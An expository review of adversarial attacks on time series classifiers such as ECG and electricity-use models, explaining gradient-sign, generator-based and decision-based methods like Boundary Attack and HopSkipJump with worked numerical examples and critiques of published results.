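# Adversarial attacks on time series classifiers by interpolation and masked noise

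## Time series classifiers and adversarial examples

A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, such as the voltages of a heartbeat or the hourly electricity use of a house. A time series classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to such a sequence. Doctors can use these classifiers to flag heart disease, and grid operators can use them to detect electricity theft.

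Anyone who can alter the measurements before they reach the classifier may be able to change the label. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, describe people with a motive to do so: an electricity thief could send falsified readings, and a fraudster could tamper with medical records where software decides on reimbursement. They also altered a spectrograph of Robusta coffee beans slightly, and a neural network then labelled the beans as Arabica, which sells for more. (A spectrograph does not record time, but researchers in this field treat any ordered sequence of values as a time series.)

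An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that its true label stays the same, but the classifier mislabels it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early instances to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. Most later research concerned images. In July 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still described attacks on time series as "an emerging area" by comparison.

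### What a classifier takes in and returns

ECG200 is a public dataset of 200 electrocardiograms (ECGs). Each ECG records the electrical activity of one heartbeat at 96 points in time. RDocumentation's *ecg200* entry lists 133 normal heartbeats and 67 with a myocardial infarction, or heart attack. A classifier for this dataset takes the 96 measurements and returns a probability for each label, such as 0.8 for normal and 0.2 for infarction. It predicts the more probable label.

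The input to a time series classifier is a list x₁, …, x_T, where T is the length of the series. A univariate series has one value at each instant, while a multivariate series has several, such as a smartwatch's acceleration readings along three axes. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* that the order of the values distinguishes time series from ordinary tabular data, because neighbouring values depend on each other.

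The traditional baseline is nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new series the label of the closest series in the training set. The distance can be Euclidean, which compares values at the same time step, or dynamic time warping (DTW), which first aligns the two series by stretching or compressing time.

A convolutional network slides short filters along the series, and each filter responds to a particular local shape. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a residual network (ResNet), a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a block's input past its layers. Their ResNet has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, with filters that span eight, five and three time steps. It then averages each filter's response over time and turns the averages into probabilities.

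A recurrent network processes the series one measurement at a time, updating a list of numbers called the hidden state at each step. The hidden state after the last step determines the label. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state each update keeps.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) attacked LSTMs in *TSFool*. They concede that more of the leading classifiers now use convolutional networks or transformers, but argue that recurrent ones remain common in practice. Research has moved away from recurrent networks. Middlehurst and colleagues roughly sorted 54 peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that proposed new classifiers for multivariate series, and classed one as recurrent and 16 as transformers.

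The LSTMs that Wang and colleagues attacked were also not especially accurate. On ECG200, their LSTM had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified test data) of 74%. Nearest-neighbour classification with plain Euclidean distance reaches 88% on the same dataset, based on the error rate in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018). On CBF, a simulated dataset, the LSTM had 75% and nearest-neighbour classification reaches 85%. A classifier that mislabels a quarter of unmodified heartbeats is fairly easy to attack, and results against it may not carry over to a more accurate one.

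### The UCR and UEA archives

Nearly all the experiments in this field use datasets from two public collections. The University of California, Riverside (UCR) released the first in 2002 with 16 univariate datasets, and expanded it to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) introduced the second, a multivariate archive from the University of East Anglia (UEA) with 30 datasets, three of them ECG problems. Middlehurst and colleagues have since enlarged it to 133 problems and renamed it Multiverse.

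The UCR datasets come with a fixed split into training and test series, so two groups running the same method should get the same result. Most of the series are also z-normalised, meaning the archivists shifted and rescaled each one to have mean zero and standard deviation one. When an attack paper reports a change of 0.1 to a normalised series, the change is therefore a tenth of that series' standard deviation, whatever the original unit was.

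Many of the datasets are small. The table of UCR datasets in *TimePoint* (2025) lists 100 training and 100 test series for ECG200, so a single heartbeat changes any percentage measured on the test set by one point. AtrialFibrillation, in the UEA archive, has 15 test series. Wang and colleagues tested their attack on AtrialFibrillation, their only multivariate dataset, and on ten univariate datasets from UCR. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested theirs on all 85 datasets then in the UCR archive.

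Dau and colleagues show how much a choice of datasets can mislead. They invented a deliberately silly distance measure that ignores the first quarter of every series, and listed 20 datasets on which it beat Euclidean distance. Across all 85 datasets, it won by at least one percentage point on only 19. Wang and colleagues say they followed the archive's guidance on selecting datasets to avoid cherry-picking, but they tested only ten of its 128 datasets.

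### Defining an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images. They made hardly perceptible changes to photographs that a network had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled them all as ostriches. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label l, their procedure looks for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, where f(x) is the label the classifier assigns to x. The exact minimum is hard to compute when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it.

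Wang and colleagues use a version in which any wrong label will do. An adversarial example is then x + z, where z is the smallest change such that

f(x + z) ≠ f(x).

This formula omits the true label, but the definition makes little sense without it. Suppose x is a normal heartbeat and z is the difference between x and a recording of an infarction. Then x + z is the infarction recording, so the predicted label should change. A changed prediction is an error only if the true label stays the same.

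Requiring z to be small is an indirect way of keeping the true label fixed. Szegedy and colleagues reason that imperceptible changes to an image do not normally change what it shows, which is hard to dispute for photographs of animals. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the requirement part of its definition, under which an adversarial example must be a "naturally-looking input". The assumption that small changes preserve the label is less secure for a heartbeat, because the difference between health and disease may lie in a small part of the trace.

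The classifier must also label the original input x correctly. If it doesn't, changing the label may correct the mistake. Papers differ in whether they include such inputs in the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs counted as fooling the classifier.

Small random noise rarely has the same effect as adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. An attacker therefore has to find the right direction in which to change the input.

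### Norms, budgets and the decision boundary

To call a change small, one needs a way to measure it. Attack papers mostly use three measures, which they call norms:

- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck).
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary Euclidean length.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

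If an attacker changes the four-point series (1.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.5) to (1.0, 2.3, 1.1, 0.5), the change is z = (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). Two values differ, so the ℓ0 norm of z is 2. The ℓ2 norm is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = √0.25 = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is 0.4, the largest absolute change.

If the attacker instead raised all four values by 0.25, the ℓ2 norm would still be 0.5, but the ℓ0 norm would be 4 and the ℓ∞ norm only 0.25. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the norm.

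The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make under a stated norm. Many attacks fix a budget and look for any change within it that alters the label, which is easier than finding the smallest such change. In one of their attacks, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues let each value change by at most ε = 0.1, which is an ℓ∞ budget. The same ℓ∞ budget allows a larger total change in a longer series. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation can reach 0.1 × √96, or about 0.98, on an ECG200 heartbeat, which has 96 values, and about 4.05 on a series from CinCECGTorso, another UCR heart dataset, which has 1,639 values per series.

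Geometrically, a heartbeat of 96 measurements is a point in 96-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. With two labels, it lies where the classifier gives each a probability of one half. The smallest adversarial change is the shortest step from x that crosses the boundary, so an attack within a budget ε can succeed only if part of the boundary lies within ε of x.

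### What the attacker may know

An attacker with white-box access knows the model and can compute its gradients. A single gradient computation shows, for each of the 96 measurements, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and how strongly. NIST acknowledges that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case.

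Wang and colleagues argue that the loop in a recurrent network prevents direct differentiation, and that unrolling it into one long chain of steps becomes slow for long series. The obstacle seems to be mainly computation time, since training an LSTM already relies on gradients through the unrolled chain, and Wang and colleagues ran six white-box attacks against their own LSTM for comparison.

Outsiders usually have less information. Some services return scores, the probability of each label. An attacker who nudges one measurement and sees the probability of "normal" fall from 0.80 to 0.78 knows that the nudge helped, and can estimate the gradient by repeating this for every measurement. Other services return only the predicted label, which is called decision-based access. The attacker then sees no change after the same nudge, because the label stays "normal" until the series crosses the decision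 boundary.

An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and submit the resulting examples to the real target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues tested six handwritten-digit classifiers and found that examples made for one caused another to err in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that adversarial time series also transfer between network designs.

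NIST calls an attack gray-box when the attacker's knowledge of the model falls between full and almost none. Wang and colleagues classify TSFool as gray-box because it needs the network's output after every time step. Some recurrent networks return these outputs in normal use. Others accept series of any length, so the attacker can get the outputs by submitting the first ten values, then the first eleven, and so on. If a network returns only its final output and accepts only complete series of a fixed length, the attacker has to read its hidden states, which amounts to partial white-box access.

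### Why changes show more in a plotted line

Two changes with equal norms can look very different to a person. Wang and colleagues altered one pixel in a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and one measurement in a heartbeat from ECG200, each by 37.72% under the ℓ∞ norm. The change is obvious in the heartbeat but hard to notice in the photograph.

Changes to a time series are easier to see than changes to an image, partly because people view the two kinds of data differently. A photograph shows a pixel's value as the shade of a tiny dot, usually surrounded by texture. A plot shows a measurement as a height and joins it to its neighbours with lines, so changing a single measurement creates a spike, which is easy to see on a smooth curve such as a heartbeat.

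Wang and colleagues call the comparison, which uses one photograph and one heartbeat, "just a toy case". A spike of the same height might well be hard to see in a jagged series, such as the readings of a motion sensor. Changing a single point is also about the most conspicuous change an attacker can make to a line. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues instead spread a low-amplitude change along a series from TwoLeadECG, another heartbeat dataset, and describe the result as imperceptible. The two examples are also unevenly matched. One measurement is about 1% of a heartbeat with 96 values, but a photograph at the usual input size for such a network, 224 by 224, has 50,176 pixels, so the equivalent change would cover more than 500 of them.

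## Attacks carried over from image recognition, from 2016

The early attacks on image classifiers relied on gradients, which are awkward to compute for a recurrent network because its hidden state feeds back into itself. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, got around this by unfolding the network in time. The hidden state after step t is hₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where φ is the network's update. Written out for three measurements, this becomes

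h₃ = φ(φ(φ(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃).

With the loop removed, the ordinary chain rule of calculus applies. Papernot and colleagues used this 1988 technique to compute the Jacobian, a table of derivatives ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ, each showing how a small change in input i affects output j.

The gradient can shrink along the unfolded chain. If the hidden state is a single number, hₜ = tanh(w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ), the derivative of the last state with respect to measurement i is

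∂h_T/∂xᵢ = u(1 − hᵢ²) × the product of w(1 − hₜ²) over all later steps t.

For the first measurement of a 96-point heartbeat, that product has 95 factors. If each factor is 0.9, the product is less than 0.0001, so the first measurement has almost no influence on the result. LSTMs have a memory cell that counteracts this shrinkage.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The attack could only swap whole words, so it used dictionary words that moved the input roughly in the direction the Jacobian indicated. Changing an average of 9.18 words per review, out of an average of 71.06, made the LSTM mislabel all 2,000 training reviews. Before the attack, its accuracy was 100% on these reviews and 78.21% on unseen ones. The changes were easy to spot. For example, one altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

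Their other experiment was closer to time series. They trained a small recurrent network to turn one artificial sequence of numbers into another, then altered two input values to change two chosen output values. They showed one example and left a quantitative evaluation to future work.

### The gradient sign methods

Papernot and colleagues also pointed out that a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), works on recurrent networks if their inputs are continuous numbers, as sensor readings are. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced it for images. The formula is

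x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

J(x, y) is the loss, which measures how badly the classifier's output fits the label y. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. If y is "normal", the loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8, and 1.61 when it is 0.2. The gradient ∇ₓ J lists how fast the loss rises with each measurement. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and ε is the ℓ∞ budget.

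For the series (1.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.5), with a gradient of (0.30, −0.02, 0.50, −0.10) and a budget of 0.1, FGSM returns (1.1, 1.9, 1.6, 0.4). If the loss were a linear function of the input, it would rise by 0.1 × (0.30 + 0.02 + 0.50 + 0.10) = 0.092, the most that any change within the budget could achieve. FGSM changes the second and third measurements by the same amount, although the second contributes only 0.002 to this rise and the third contributes 0.05.

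The loss of a neural network is not a straight line, so the gradient at x becomes less reliable further from x. The basic iterative method (BIM), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, therefore takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))).

Here α is the step size and x⁽⁰⁾ is the original series. The clip function keeps each measurement within ε of its original value. If ε is 0.1, it reduces a measurement that started at 1.0 and has reached 1.12 to 1.1. Some papers call BIM iterative FGSM, or iFGSM. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as BIM with a random starting point.

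The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack minimises ‖z‖₂² + c·g(x + z) rather than keeping the change z within a fixed budget. The function g is positive while the classifier scores the original label highest and zero once another label scores higher. The attacker runs gradient descent with several values of the constant c, which usually gives a smaller change than FGSM but takes far more computation.

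### The first test on the whole UCR archive

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM against their ResNet on all 85 UCR datasets. They chose the budget of ε = 0.1 heuristically, taking it from the image literature rather than checking what people notice in a plotted line. This budget is a tenth of the full range for an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a tenth of a standard deviation for a z-normalised series.

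FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. These are probably percentage points rather than relative falls, though the paper doesn't specify. For example, the Beef dataset has 30 test series, and its reported falls of 56.7% and 66.7% correspond to 17 and 20 of them. Both attacks lowered accuracy on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, where the ResNet had overfitted and was only 30% accurate before the attacks.

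The averages are a slightly imprecise measure of success. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did not use the test labels, so the attack pushed each series away from the label the ResNet had predicted, even if that label was wrong. When there are only two labels, flipping a wrong prediction corrects it. On Ham, which contains spectrographs of Spanish and French hams, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%. Flipping every prediction would have reduced it to 20%, so the attack may have changed almost all of them.

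Taking more steps helped most when the budget was large. As the budget grew on FordA, a dataset of engine noise, BIM brought accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM became ineffective. FGSM's single long step can carry the series past the region where the gradient is informative.

Short series were harder to attack, because the same ℓ∞ budget allows a smaller total change in them. ItalyPowerDemand, with 24 values per series, was the second most resistant dataset. The example from it that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plot needed a budget of at least 0.3 under FGSM. Three simulated datasets were also among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed these classes to look different, so small changes do not turn one into another.

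In a test of transfer, the series altered to fool the ResNet also lowered the accuracy of a fully convolutional network (FCN), by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need the exact model, but the FCN closely resembles the ResNet. It was trained on the same series, and its filters span the same eight, five and three time steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the altered series would also fool a recurrent network or a nearest-neighbour classifier.

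### Generators trained against a substitute

Nearest-neighbour classification with DTW has no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the same training series closest. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked this classifier through a substitute model in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*.

They first trained a small convolutional network, the student, to reproduce the target's predictions, which is called distillation. In their black-box setting, they trained the student using only the label the target assigned to each series, which is decision-based access. In their white-box setting, they also used the target's probabilities. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, they derived these probabilities from its distances to the closest training series of each class.

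Then they trained a second network to do the attacking. Baluja and Fischer had proposed this idea for images under the name adversarial transformation network. The network, or generator, takes a series x and outputs an altered series x̂. Karim and colleagues also gave it the student's gradient at x. Training minimises

L = β · Lₓ(x̂, x) + L_y(s(x̂), r(s(x), t)),

where s(x) is the student's probabilities for x. The Lₓ term penalises distance between the altered and original series, and β sets its weight. The L_y term compares the student's probabilities for x̂ with a doctored version of its probabilities for x, in which the function r has put the target label t on top. Suppose the student gives "normal" 0.8 and "infarction" 0.2, and the attacker wants "infarction". Karim and colleagues replace the 0.2 by 1.5 times the largest probability, which is 1.2, and rescale the pair to 0.4 and 0.6.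 The generator thus has to make the wrong label win, though only by a modest margin.

They tested this on 42 UCR datasets. They trained the student and generator on half of each test set, so that the attack would not use the target's training data, and counted successes on that same half. An altered series counted as a success only if the target had labelled the original correctly. The generator also produced adversarial examples from the other half without retraining.

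The attack worked best when the generator could train directly on an FCN's gradients. On NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax1, a set of fetal heart recordings, it produced 915 adversarial series against the FCN with white-box access and 28 with labels only. It produced 758 against nearest-neighbour classification with DTW, also with labels only.

The paper's discussion is inconsistent about which classifier better resisted the black-box attack. One passage says the attack produced more adversarial series against the FCN than against the DTW classifier, but another says it produced the fewest against the FCN. The detailed counts support the second passage, with fewer successes against the FCN on 32 of the 42 datasets. The paper's conclusion that the FCN is easier to attack therefore holds only for white-box access.

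These attacks also made much larger changes than those of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. On ECG200, the black-box attack against the FCN made a mean squared change of 0.138, which is a typical change of 0.37 per measurement, or more than a third of a standard deviation. Karim and colleagues nevertheless describe the black-box changes against the FCN as indiscernible. An FGSM change with ε = 0.1 has a mean squared size of 0.01.

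The counts also depend heavily on the label the attacker aims for. Karim and colleagues always aimed for class 1. On the Trace dataset, this produced one adversarial series in the white-box attack on the FCN and none in the other three attacks. Aiming for class 2 raised the white-box count from 1 to 37. Their claim that all 42 datasets were vulnerable is true, but for Trace it depends on a single series in the main experiment.

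Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, applied the same method to 18 multivariate datasets, summing the DTW distances of the channels. The pattern was similar. On CharacterTrajectories, which records pen movements, they found 706 adversarial series with white-box access to the FCN and nine with labels only. At least one attack succeeded against each classifier on every dataset, although on Cricket only one adversarial series succeeded against the DTW classifier.

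Harford and colleagues describe attacking half of each test set, but some of their counts of adversarial series are higher than that would allow. They report 223 for ArticularyWordRecognition, which has 300 test series, so half would be 150. For AtrialFibrillation they report 13 when the attack aims for class 1, and half of its 15 test series is seven or eight. The counts may cover more than half of the test series, but one can't convert them into success rates without knowing how many series were attacked.

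### GENADA

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, returned to the generator idea in August 2026, mainly to save time. BIM has to compute a fresh gradient through the classifier at every step for every series. A trained generator G produces the whole perturbation in one pass:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x)).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no measurement can change by more than ε. Training adjusts the generator's weights, but not the classifier's, until the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability. The method so far handles only datasets with two labels.

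Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function when they run the attack, so that every measurement moves by exactly ε. They can't do this in training because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero and gives no gradient to learn from. The switch can change the perturbation considerably. If the generator outputs (2.0, 0.1, −0.5) and ε is 0.3, tanh gives changes of about (0.29, 0.03, −0.14), while sign gives (0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which moves the second measurement ten times as far.

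An iterative version applies the generator T times with a budget of ε/T at each step. To save memory, training at first computes gradients through only the last few steps, then gradually includes more.

Baronov and colleagues distilled a student from an attack, rather than from a classifier as Karim and colleagues had done. They ran iFGSM once on the training series, stored the perturbations, and trained a generator as the student to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference. The generator keeps tanh when it attacks because iFGSM's perturbations can take values between −ε and ε. For example, a measurement that moved up in seven of ten steps and down in three ends at 0.4ε, which a generator restricted to ±ε could not reproduce.

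The experiments used three UCR datasets: PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (spectrographs of fruit purée). The targets were an LSTM, a convolutional network called ResCNN and a transformer called PatchTST. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of all test series whose predicted label changed.

| Dataset | Target | FGSM | iFGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
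|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
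| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

iFGSM had the highest fooling rate in six of the nine cases, and its average was 80%, compared with 71% for GENADA and 74% for the iterative version. The comparison favours the generators somewhat, since the table reports the best result across several generator designs. The budget was also between 0.3 and 0.4, at least three times what Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed.

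On PowerCons, iFGSM fooled the LSTM on only 11.3% of the series, fewer than single-step FGSM did, while iterative GENADA fooled it on 67.4%. Adversarial examples within the budget evidently existed, so iFGSM's low success rate suggests a problem with the gradients or the step size rather than a robust classifier.

How well the distilled students performed depended on how much training data they had. On Strawberry, with 613 training series, the best students generally came close to the fooling rate of their iFGSM teacher, and students of one design exceeded it on two of the three targets. On GunPoint, which has only 50 training series, the weaker designs fell well below the teacher's fooling rate.

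Baronov and colleagues plot the time each attack took instead of listing it, and report that GENADA and its iterative version were the fastest, but these times exclude training. They allowed up to 200 passes over the training set, which for the 180 training series of PowerCons requires 36,000 gradient computations through the classifier. Ten-step iFGSM could attack 3,600 series with the same number. Training usually levelled off after 10 to 100 passes, so the number needed may be lower, but a generator still saves time only for someone who wants to attack many series.

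The training method also conflicts with the black-box claim. Baronov and colleagues first assume an attacker who has no access to the model and cannot compute its gradients, but the generator is trained using those gradients. They acknowledge this later and offer the distilled student as a remedy. However, the student's training data come from iFGSM, which also needs the gradients, though only once per training series. GENADA is therefore a white-box attack that no longer needs the model after training, which could suit an attacker with only temporary access.

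An outsider who has never had access to the target's gradients would need to train the generator on a substitute, as Karim and colleagues did, or collect the perturbations with an attack that works without gradients, a possibility Baronov and colleagues mention. They also found that a generator can work with a different architecture from its target's, but this doesn't remove the need for the target's gradients in training.

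### Sawtooth and spikes

The gradient sign methods treat a series as an unordered list of numbers. FGSM moves each measurement up or down by ε according to its own gradient, regardless of how its neighbours move. Where the sign flips between two neighbouring measurements, the difference between them changes by 2ε, which is 0.8 standard deviations with a budget of 0.4. Repeated sign flips turn a smooth curve into a sawtooth.

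The usual norms don't measure how jagged a perturbation is. For example, the changes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) have the same ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but the first has one jump and the second has five. Baronov and colleagues report that FGSM and iFGSM often leave visible high-frequency artifacts. The perturbations from their own generators were smoother in some cases and more conspicuous in others.

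Changing only a few measurements, as Papernot and colleagues did with the Jacobian, risks producing spikes. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) compares altering one point of a series to altering an entire line of an image. From 2020, other researchers tried to make the perturbation smooth, while some worked on detectors for altered series.

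## Searching for the decision boundary by interpolation, from 2018

An attacker with decision-based access usually learns nothing from a small trial change to a series. But if the attacker has a second series that the classifier labels differently, the decision boundary must lie between the two, and a short search will find it.

### Bisection

Let x be the series to attack and b the series with the other label. Interpolation mixes them:

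x(α) = (1 − α)x + αb.

At α = 0 the mixture is x, and at α = 1 it is b. At α = 0.25, every measurement has moved a quarter of the way from its value in x to its value in b. In bisection, the attacker starts with the range from 0 to 1 and submits the mixture at the midpoint, α = 0.5. If the classifier returns the original label, the attacker keeps the upper half of the range. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the lower half. The attacker then submits the midpoint of that half and continues halving the range in the same way.

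Each query halves the range, so its width after n queries is 2⁻ⁿ. To locate the crossing within a tolerance τ, the attacker needs 2⁻ⁿ ≤ τ, which means

n ≥ log₂(1/τ).

A tolerance of 0.001 takes 10 queries, and a tolerance of 0.000001 takes 20. If the attacker states the tolerance as a distance η instead, the condition becomes n ≥ log₂(‖b − x‖/η), where ‖b − x‖ is the distance between the two series. Doubling that distance adds only one query.

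Bisection finds a crossing, but not always the one closest to x. Suppose the label changes at α = 0.3, back at 0.45 and again at 0.8. The first midpoint, 0.5, gets the original label, so the attacker discards the lower half and ends up at 0.8. Trying a few evenly spaced values of α first would reduce this risk.

The search also relies on consistent answers, because one wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half that contains the crossing. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right about 35% of the time. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts a bisection-based attack to classifiers whose answers are partly random.

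### A worked example

Take x = (0, 0, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 1, 1), and suppose the label flips when 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ exceeds 2.5. Every measurement of the mixture equals α, so the sum is 6α. Five halvings give:

| Query | α | Sum | Label | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | changed | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | original | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 2.25 | original | 0.375 to 0.5 |
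| 4 | 0.4375 | 2.625 | changed | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 2.4375 | original | 0.40625 to 0.4375 |

The exact crossing is at α = 2.5/6, or about 0.4167. The attacker has to submit the upper end of the range, 0.4375, because the lower end still gets the original label.

The crossing point lies 2 × 0.4167 = 0.833 from x in the ℓ2 norm. The nearest boundary point, (0.625, 0.208, 0.208, 0.208), is only 2.5/√(3² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 0.722 away. Reaching it changes the first measurement most because the classifier gives that measurement three times the weight of each of the others. The direction from x to b does not depend on these weights, and the path to the boundary in that direction is 15% longer.

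When the boundary is flat, the path to it along the line to b is 1/cos θ times as long as the shortest path, where θ is the angle between the two. Here θ is 30°, so the path is 1.15 times as long as the shortest one. At 80° it would be nearly six times as long.

The best direction also depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the straight line in this example is optimal. It changes no measurement by more than 0.417, while the nearest point under ℓ2 changes the first measurement by 0.625.

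### Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, used random steps to shorten the path. Its Boundary Attack starts from an input that already has a wrong label, however far it is from the original. This input is random noise if any wrong label will do, or, if the attacker wants a particular label, a real example that the classifier gives that label.

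In each round, the attack first takes a random sideways step that stays the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, it then takes a small step towards the original and checks the label again. It discards any step that restores the original label.

Suppose the attack in the worked example has reached (0.43, 0.43, 0.43, 0.43), which is 0.86 from x. A round that ends at (0.55, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) gives a sum of 2.64, so the label is still wrong, and the distance has fallen to 0.79. A sideways step to about (0.33, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46) gives a sum of 2.37, which restores the original label, so the attack rejects the step.

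The attack adjusts the size of its sideways steps according to how many of them keep the wrong label. Near a flat boundary, about half should keep it. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, so the attack shortens them. The attack has converged when its steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

On ImageNet photographs, Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those of gradient attacks. Against one network, its median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for C&W and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. DeepFool is a white-box attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps straight towards it.

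Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image. C&W ran the network 16,000 times and computed as many gradients, while DeepFool needed about 7 runs and 37 gradients. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can stop Boundary Attack much earlier. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, they saw a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

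Hiding a network's gradients does not defend against Boundary Attack, because the attack doesn't use them. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that leaves the gradients close to zero. FGSM failed completely against these networks, but Boundary Attack succeeded. On handwritten digits, its median squared change was 0.0042, slightly larger than the 0.0036 for an ordinary network. Since it needs no gradients, it should also work on nearest-neighbour classification with DTW, which Karim and colleagues could attack only through a substitute model.

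### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the changed and unchanged labels alike to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round of their attack has three steps:

1. Bisect between the current adversarial point and the original x to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the gradient direction there from labels.
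3. Step in that direction, away from the boundary and further into the region with the wrong label.

The next round begins by bisecting towards x again. Since the attack has moved sideways, this bisection usually reaches the boundary at a point closer to x.

For the second step, the attack draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and submits the boundary point shifted by a small amount δ in each. It records sᵢ = +1 if the classifier returns the wrong label and −1 if it returns the original one. The estimate is

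v = (1/B) × the sum of sᵢuᵢ.

Directions into the wrong-label region count positively and those back towards the original label count negatively, so movements across the boundary add up while movements along it tend to cancel out.

A single label can't show how much a measurement matters. In the worked example, raising x₁ alone and raising x₂ alone both give the changed label, although x₁ has three times the weight. The difference in weight shows up when random directions raise some measurements and lower others, because x₁ then determines the label more often than x₂ does. The average therefore points mostly along x₁.

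Suppose the estimate is exact and the attack starts at the crossing that bisection found, 0.833 from x. The first step is as long as the current distance to x and leads to about (1.14, 0.66, 0.66, 0.66). Bisecting back towards x gives (0.53, 0.31, 0.31, 0.31), which is 0.747 from x. This first round removes about three quarters of the excess over the minimum distance of 0.722. A second round, with a shorter step, reduces the distance to 0.730.

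Estimates are noisy in practice, so the attack uses more directions each round, with 100√t in round t. A budget of 1,000 queries allows about five rounds. Bisection uses a small share of the queries. For ℓ2 attacks, Chen and colleagues set its tolerance at d^(−3/2), where d is the number of values in the input. That takes 10 halvings for a heartbeat with 96 values and 26 for a colour photograph with 150,528.

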